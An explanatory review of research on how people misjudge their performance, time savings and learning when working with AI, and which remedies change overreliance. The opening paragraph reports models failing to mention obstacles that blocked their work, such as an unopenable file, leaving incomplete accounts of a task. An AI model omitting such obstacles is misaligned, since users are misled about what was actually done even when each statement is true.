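In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

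An omission of this kind can mislead a user even if everything the model writes is true. Suppose she asks for a summary of five sales reports, one of which the model cannot open. If it accurately summarises the other four and doesn't mention the fifth, the summary contains no overconfident claim for her to doubt, but she will think it covers all five reports. Tests that compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answers are right would not detect the omission. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions.

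## How working with AI distorts people's judgement of their own performance

People who finish a task with an AI system's help find it hard to judge how well it went, how much time the system saved and how much they learned, because they never see how the same task would have gone without AI. If they overrate the benefit, they have little reason to rely on the system less next time.

### Twenty law-school problems with ChatGPT

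In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (journal version titled *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test to 246 people in the US. Participants had ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, open beside each problem. They had to send it at least one prompt per problem and could copy the whole problem with a button. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

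Before and after the test, participants also estimated three scores: their own with ChatGPT's help, their own without it, and ChatGPT's alone.

| Score out of 20 | Expected before | Estimated after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 |

ChatGPT's actual score is an average over 100 runs. The 9.45 comes from Jansen and colleagues' logic test, which used the same problems.

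Participants did better than people without AI, but they overestimated their scores by an average of 3.5 points. Nobody got more than 16 problems right, so the average estimate was higher than the best score.

The participants also did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. Fernandes and colleagues point out that 55% of them beat ChatGPT's average of 13.65, with scores of 14, 15 or 16. But someone who copied every ChatGPT answer would probably beat that average about half the time, so the 55% figure doesn't show that these participants improved on ChatGPT's answers.

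Participants' confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Confidence scored 0.62 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 36 of the 246 participants, it did no better than chance.

Many participants seem to have made little attempt to judge ChatGPT's answers. When asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, adds that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per problem. The average was about 2.4, so a minority must have sent many more.

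### Overrating the system and the result together

Participants overrated ChatGPT by 4.1 points, slightly more than they overrated their own scores with it. Someone who mostly copies ChatGPT's answers will expect to score about as well as she thinks ChatGPT does. She may therefore overestimate her own score mainly because she overrates ChatGPT.

The 17.74 is probably a little too high. Participants' answers varied more than a scale from 0 to 20 allows, so some people must have entered numbers outside it. But the answers from people who scored 14 and people who scored 16 show no sign of this problem, and their averages, 17.7 and 18.0 respectively, are still far above ChatGPT's real score.

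Someone who thinks ChatGPT gets 17.74 out of 20 right expects about 2.3 errors. It made 6.35 on average, so checking its answers would seem only about a third as useful as it was.

Participants in the fake-review study instead underrated the AI, perhaps because they were unfamiliar with it, whereas people had high expectations of ChatGPT before they started.

### Whether the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared

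Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect had disappeared among people who used ChatGPT, although the pattern seems at first to be present. The 110 people with the lowest scores overestimated their performance by 4.5 points, and the 22 with the highest scores overestimated theirs by 1.7.

They based this on a statistical model in which each person has a skill level, θ. The function Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability:

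- actual share of right answers = Φ(θ)
- estimated share of right answers = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

The bias, b, moves everyone's estimate in the same direction. Fernandes and colleagues call σ metacognitive noise. When σ is above 1, people's estimates depend less on their skill and bunch near the middle of the scale, so low scorers guess too high and high scorers guess too low. In this model, a Dunning-Kruger effect requires both b above 0 and σ above 1.

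For people without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. For people with ChatGPT, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. These values imply the following estimates:

| Actual score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Without AI, the weakest of these three people overestimates their own performance by 3 points and the strongest underestimates theirs by about 1 point. With ChatGPT, all three overestimate their performance by between 2 and 3.5 points.

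A bias that affects everyone equally can still make low scorers look worse at judging themselves, because high scorers have less room to overestimate. Someone who got 16 right can overestimate by at most 4 points. With the model's values, this limit would produce roughly half of the difference in overestimation between the lowest and highest scorers. Luck in people's scores could explain the rest.

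ChatGPT made people's scores more alike, with more than half of participants scoring 14, 15 or 16, so the absence of a Dunning-Kruger effect doesn't mean that it made unskilled people better judges of themselves. When the AI does most of the reasoning, a score is a poor measure of the person's own skill. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they did.

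### A second study with its own control group

The first study compared ChatGPT users with people whom other researchers had tested years earlier. For the second, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people to work with ChatGPT and 250 to work without AI. They promised everyone a £0.50 bonus for estimating their score accurately, in case participants in the first study had not bothered to think about their estimates. After exclusions, 452 people remained.

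| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Even with the bonus, ChatGPT users overestimated their scores, but people without AI overestimated theirs just as much. ChatGPT users scored 3.60 points higher than people without AI and gave estimates that were 3.51 points higher, so they allowed almost exactly for the help they had received. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups.

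The second study weakens the case that working with AI causes people to overestimate themselves. In the first study, the bias was about twice as large with ChatGPT as in older data from people working without AI. In the second, it was 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.95) without AI, with no clear difference between them. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the second study was less precise because it was smaller. But imprecision doesn't explain why the bias without AI was so much larger than the 0.23 (0.21 to 0.25) in the older data. The two groups without AI seem to have differed in some other way, which makes the older data a poor comparison.

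The second comparison has a flaw too. The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rush also misjudge their scores, these exclusions could have changed the result.

The second study partly supports the claim about the Dunning-Kruger effect. The noise value, σ, was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with ChatGPT, but the interval for ChatGPT users ran from 0.93 to 1.36, so a weak version of the effect could have remained.

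### Technical knowledge of AI

People who said they knew more about how AI works overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 among ChatGPT users in the second, so self-reported technical knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants who reported more technical knowledge did not score significantly higher or lower.

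Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants rated their own knowledge, however, so the study doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Someone who tends to rate herself generously will report both more knowledge and a higher score. A short test of what participants knew about AI would avoid this problem.

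### What a stronger model would change

GPT-4o got about 68% of these problems right, and current models are much stronger. Suppose a newer model gets 19 of the 20 right and a user copies all its answers. If she estimates her score at 17.13, as ChatGPT users did on average in the second study, she now underestimates it by almost two points instead of overestimating it, even though she has no more insight than before.

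The size of the overestimate therefore depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. If people expect a new model to do as well as usual, a similar error could return on harder questions that it gets wrong a third of the time. People's tendency to be almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones is a more lasting problem, because a better model's remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot.

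### Expected and actual savings on simple tasks

People also use AI to save time, and may misjudge how much it saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,691 people. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56, finding another word for "enjoy" or writing a short thank-you message. Participants who used AI had a GPT-4o chatbot on the same page as the task.

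In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without help from an AI chatbot or another person. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
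| Actual effort (7-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The actual time saving was not statistically significant. On the easier half of the tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it.

People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI but underestimated how long they would take with a chatbot. Writing prompts took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than people had predicted for the whole task with AI. They accurately judged the effort of using AI but overestimated how hard the tasks would be without it. AI did save some effort, so people who use it to make a task easier are partly right.

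In another experiment, people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and did so on 47% of tasks. A separate group who only read the tasks said they would prefer to use it on 33%. Yu and colleagues take the difference to show that people don't realise how much they use AI. Because different people made the predictions and the choices, the experiment does not show that anyone misjudged their own use. Some people may also have used the chatbot because it was on the page, when they would not have opened one at home.

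The third experiment tested whether experience corrects these beliefs. People who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. They were also slightly less likely to agree that the later tasks were faster to do alone. However, two tasks in one sitting give people little experience, and Yu and colleagues concede that participants may have just kept working the way they had started.

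Asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56 is wasteful, but it isn't overreliance if the answer is right. The link to overreliance is indirect, because a user who thinks AI saves her 56 seconds on a task may use it more often and not notice that checking the answer would take up all the time saved.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers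 mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Effect of allowing AI on completion time | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while developers thought it had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would mean developers' estimates were off by 22 percentage points.

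The developers' own records of their working times contained evidence of the slowdown, but each task was different and each developer did it only once. Someone who spends two hours on a bug with AI can't compare that with the time the same bug would have taken without it. Random assignment made the comparison possible across many tasks, but people can't assign their tasks this way in ordinary work.

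Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the slowdown would occur in other settings. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high quality standards, and the developers knew them well, so AI helped them less than it would on unfamiliar code.

### Later measurements of developers' productivity

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

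METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The lower pay of $50 an hour may also have put people off.

Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% across all tasks.

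METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported larger gains from newer models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial measures the improvement from one model to the other, not the total benefit of using either.

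A developer who believes that AI speeds her up is therefore more likely to be right now than in early 2025, but she may still exaggerate the effect. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of the gap is reasonable, since people can use AI to quickly build things that aren't very important, such as an interactive chart that nobody would otherwise have made.

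METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

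People may overestimate how much AI helps them because they judge by the part of the work it speeds up most. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Mert Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%. People still had to do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. A developer who judged her productivity by lines of code would therefore overestimate how much AI had increased the software that reached her users.

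### Better practice and worse exams

In education, good results with AI can hide a loss of learning. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a field experiment with 994 participants in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave students two GPT-4 tutoring systems. Students using the basic system performed 48% better in practice sessions, but on a later exam without AI they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The other system, which included features to protect learning, raised practice performance by 127% and largely avoided the harm.

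A student who judged her learning by her practice results with the basic system would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The exam results alone can't show whether students made this mistake, because that requires knowing what scores they expected.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared the predicted and actual scores of 704 learners in five groups on a final test of six questions. On average, learners in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI without added safeguards. The differences between the five groups were not significant, so the study gives no clear evidence that learning with AI makes people overrate what they have learned.

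### Koch's model of decoupling

Koch argues that AI separates things that normally go together: the quality of a person's work, how well she understands it, how good she thinks she is, and how accurate that opinion is. A beginner can usually get some idea of her level from how her essay reads, but an essay she writes with AI may read like an expert's. Koch therefore thinks it is too simple to say that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect.

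He calls this AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling, and defines it by three conditions:

1. Output improves much more than understanding.
2. People's opinion of themselves rises about as much as their output.
3. The match between their confidence and their competence gets worse or fails to improve.

The experiment by Bastani and colleagues supports the first condition, because students with the basic system did much better during practice but worse in the exam.

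Koch's claim also requires people to mistake the AI's competence for their own, and this second condition has less support than it seems to. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users scored higher than other people, and their estimates of their scores were higher by almost the same amount. But the researchers had asked how many problems they solved using the AI, so their estimates should have been higher and aren't evidence of that mistake.

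In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, participants also estimated how well they would do without AI. The average estimate was 11.64 before they worked with ChatGPT and 11.61 afterwards. Participants may have overrated their unaided ability, but working on 20 problems with ChatGPT did not raise their opinion of it. They seem to have kept ChatGPT's contribution separate from their own. Copying may have made this easy, because someone who pastes in a question and accepts the reply knows who did the work. Someone who writes a report with AI over several days, mixing its sentences with their own, could find the two contributions harder to separate.

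The third condition is hard to disprove because it holds both when people become worse at judging themselves and when nothing changes. Koch cites the first study as evidence that AI widens the gap between people's estimated and actual scores, but in the second study the gap was no wider with ChatGPT. He also cites the experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards an AI's, but that experiment had no group working without AI.

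Koch presents the model as a synthesis of existing research and acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from a few kinds of task. The model also allows for both overreliance and under-reliance, depending on how a person formed her opinion of herself, so neither error alone would count against it. To test the second condition directly, researchers could give some people AI for several months of their usual work, then ask everyone to predict how well they would do on a test without it, and have them take the test.

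## Which remedies change reliance

A remedy for overreliance can change what a user believes about the system, what she believes about herself, or how much checking she does.

| Remedy | What the user sees | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice that the AI makes mistakes | Belief about the system |
| AI literacy training | A lesson on how AI works and where it fails | Belief about the system |
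| Explanation of the AI's general logic | How the AI weighs each fact across all cases | Belief about oneself |
| Cognitive forcing | A question or a delay before she can accept the answer | Effort spent on checking |
| Evidence | The documents behind the answer | Effort needed to check |

### Swapping one error for the other

The person and the AI disagree on 40 of the hundred cases used earlier. The AI is right in 25 of these and the person in 15. Suppose she can't tell when the AI is right and accepts its answer in 60% of the disagreements. Remedy A makes her more suspicious of all its answers, so she accepts 40%. Remedy B helps her spot some of its errors, so she still accepts 60% of its answers when it is right, but only 40% when it is wrong.

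| | Useful corrections accepted (of 25) | Right answers given up (of 15) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 15 | 9 | 66 |
| Remedy A | 10 | 6 | 64 |
| Remedy B | 15 | 6 | 69 |

Both remedies cut overreliance by a third, so they would look equally effective in a trial that measured only overreliance. But remedy A lowers her score, because she avoids three harmful changes and loses five useful corrections.

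Remedy A may still be worthwhile if accepting a harmful suggestion is more than about 1.7 times as bad as missing a useful correction. It also does less damage if suspicion leads the user to check an answer instead of rejecting it, since she loses time but not the correction.

Real remedies often resemble remedy A. *To rely or not to rely* tested three interventions: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

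### Warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the kind of notice that many chatbots display. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw a message, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

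Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so the warning could still have a fairly large effect in either direction.

These students also gave the advice about half as much weight as people in earlier advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly lower their opinion of it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advice far more often, so a warning could have reduced their reliance more.

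The trial shows only that the warning did not noticeably change how often students took advice. It does not measure overreliance. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not clearly accepted a wrong answer.

### Scepticism that does not lead to checking

A warning may make people more sceptical without changing what they do. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to chatbots that answer on behalf of an organisation such as a company or hospital. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A user can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss an error.

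The review cites evidence that the same people can be both sceptical of AI and reliant on it. In a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims written by an AI. Liu and colleagues watched 77 people use a language model for tasks such as planning a trip. The model gave some false information, and one habit of the people who over-relied on it most was to hesitate over a false statement and then accept it.

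Most of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance but not scepticism. When a warning has no effect on reliance, such studies can't show whether people ignored it or became more sceptical but relied on the AI just as much. The medical trial weakly suggests the second. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it (p = 0.059).

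Checking takes effort, and a general warning doesn't tell people what to check. Specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people caught more errors on three kinds of task after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest giving the public plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, since few people know what a benchmark score of 85% means for their own questions.

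Organisations also give people reasons not to check. An airline that puts a chatbot on its own website invites customers to treat the answers as official. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a customer, although the correct information was elsewhere on the site. It is becoming less plausible for lawyers to say they didn't know about AI hallucinations, but by May 2026 a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving them. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that awareness may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome.

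### Training in AI literacy

Users can learn more from training than from a one-line warning. In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin tested short tutorials on machine learning. After an interactive tutorial about the particular model, people who were good at the task relied less on the model for unfamiliar kinds of cases, but the reliance of people who were bad at the task did not change.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some final-year school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students then solved mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, the text did not significantly reduce overreliance,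 and it led students to reject more of the correct advice.

The students who read the text therefore made more errors of one kind, without a clear fall in overreliance. But the trial had only 36 participants, according to Puppart's thesis, *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele* (2025), so it could easily have missed a moderate fall.

Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and revised it. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils were not told that three of the prompts left out important information.

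| Suggested prompts accepted | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |

Pupils who had attended accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts and did not reject significantly more of the complete ones. When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for pupils who had not attended. Their final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

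This is more encouraging, but the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so the pupils who remained in the sample may have been keener. Accepting a poor prompt is also a different mistake from accepting a wrong answer, although pupils who attended the workshop were better at judging the chatbot's answers too.

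Feedback on each answer can teach people how reliable a system is, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it seemed to increase overreliance on an assistant that had always been right.

### Explanations that change people's view of themselves

The tutorial by He and colleagues and the calibration feedback by Ma and colleagues were both meant to correct people's beliefs about their own competence, but neither clearly improved how people chose between their own answer and the AI's. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) had more success with a less direct approach. They showed people how an AI reasons in general, which led some to notice what they had overlooked.

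In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of flats. For each flat, they chose whether their own estimate or the AI's would count, without seeing the AI's estimate. Some agents first saw graphs of how each feature, such as living space or year of construction, affected the AI's estimates. An estimate was right if it came within 10% of the listing price.

| | No graphs | Graphs |
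|---|---|---|
| Share of own estimates that agents expected to be right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share actually right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Flats left to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the estimates that counted | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The graphs made agents less overconfident without significantly changing their accuracy or their opinion of the AI's accuracy.

The AI was much better at the task than the agents, so anything that made them delegate more would have reduced the average error. But more delegation alone, with the same average errors on kept and delegated flats, would have reduced the overall error only to about €290,000. The rest of the improvement suggests that agents also chose better which flats to keep. Agents who saw the graphs made smaller errors on the flats they kept, but only when they had seen a flat's details before deciding, so they had probably not become better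 at estimating prices. They still kept too many flats, since leaving all of them to the AI would have given an average error of €113,524.

A second experiment tested whether the graphs helped people tell easy cases from hard ones. Finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans, and rated their confidence in each case. In an earlier test, other people had got 80.5% of the easy loans right and 46.2% of the hard ones.

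| Confidence in own prediction | No graphs | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy loans | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard loans | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell more on the hard loans, where people had been overconfident, but it also fell on the easy loans, where they were already underconfident. The difference in confidence between easy and hard loans grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points, still far smaller than the 34-point difference in accuracy. Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

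The graphs reduced confidence mainly among people who thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own. This helps if the AI has learned something true that they missed, but if it has learned a misleading pattern, the graphs could make an expert doubt a sound judgement. Participants never saw the AI's answers before deciding, so Von Zahn and colleagues did not test how people respond to wrong advice.

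### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes users stop and think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them give their own answer first or wait before seeing the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it on decisions about nutrition. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), it reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction would therefore be tempted to remove those versions.

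Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment also suggests that answering first may work somewhat like remedy A, changing how often people rely on the AI without making them better at choosing when to rely on it.

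Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on longer texts from a language model. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. After rating how ready the work was, participants answered one, both or neither of two questions, and then gave written feedback. One question asked what the AI had assumed when it planned a particular step. The other asked what would happen if the most important step failed or changed.

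People who answered only the question about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered only the what-if question accepted it most often. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance. Neither differed significantly from people who had no question, so that comparison doesn't show that forcing people to answer a question reduced overreliance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected work that had no error.

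A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, probably also favours the assumptions question, although its reported result appears to show the opposite. It puts the odds of accurate feedback less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question (odds ratio 0.45). But it also shows people doing better on the flawed tasks than on the others, and both results contradict the simple percentages. The most likely explanation is that the analysis estimated the odds of inaccurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question more than halved those odds, which would be good evidence for this kind of forcing.

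Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it was associated with the most overreliance. As with explanations, a designer who asks users which version they prefer could choose the wrong one.

### Showing the evidence

A designer can make checking easier instead of making people work harder. In Chen and colleagues' study, example-based explanations did this when they revealed that the AI had got similar cases wrong. Warren and colleagues gave people the evidence itself.

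In the main experiment, 208 people each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and how certain it was. Two documents the AI had used were one click away on the same page. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, all participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

Participants used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones, and the explanations did not significantly change these rates. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Putting the evidence on the page probably helped, but the task also asked people to judge claims, which gave them more reason to read the evidence than an ordinary chatbot user has.

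Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so access to that evidence can't explain the 37-point difference. A comparison group that saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty would show how much the documents added. Participants also chose more research for 27% of the correct predictions. Further research would take time but would not necessarily lead to a wrong answer, as rejecting a correct prediction would.

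Explanations seemed to replace some of the reading. Participants who got no explanation opened 83% of the available documents or document sets, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that got one. People who trusted the AI more also said they used the evidence less (correlation −0.29), so those most likely to accept a wrong answer may also be the least likely to check the evidence.

Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess the sources, and some found documents with statistics more credible. A user on the open web must also find the right documents and judge whether to believe them.

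### What a trial must measure

To show that a remedy improves discrimination, a trial has to include both right and wrong advice and record how often people accept each. One measure that combines the two rates is sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts 60% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a d′ of 0. With Remedy A she accepts 40% of each, so her d′ stays at 0. Remedy B raises it to about 0.5.

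Clerc and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of how well pupils distinguished complete from incomplete suggested prompts. It was 0.53 for pupils who had attended the workshop and 0.28 for the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The workshop had a significant effect on acceptance of incomplete prompts but not of complete ones. However, the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.23), so the results do not establish that pupils became more selective rather than less likely to accept prompts in general.

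Whether a remedy helps also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a remedy lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and of right advice from 90% to 85%, among people who have no answer of their own. They become better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rises from 1.03 to 1.29). If half of 100 answers are wrong, as in the trial by Puppart and Aru, the remedy prevents 10 errors and loses 2.5 right answers. If only five are wrong, it prevents one error and loses 4.75 right answers. When a trial reports both acceptance rates, readers can work out the effect for a system with a different error rate.

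Trials also need enough wrong advice to detect a change, which the study by Ma and colleagues may have lacked.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording scepticism, attempted checks, successful checks and reliance separately, which would show why a remedy failed. What people say they would do is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues measured whether brief health education changed people's intention to ask ChatGPT health questions. That intention doesn't show whether they would accept a wrong answer. In the French workshop study, pupils' questionnaire scores did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

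A remedy may work only while users have it. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a trial that gives classes support in evaluating AI advice, then removes the support and measures how appropriately students rely on the same advice. This design can show whether students gain a lasting skill or are only more careful while they have the support. But Xiong registered the trial retrospectively, so we can't confirm from the registration that the main outcomes were fixed in advance.
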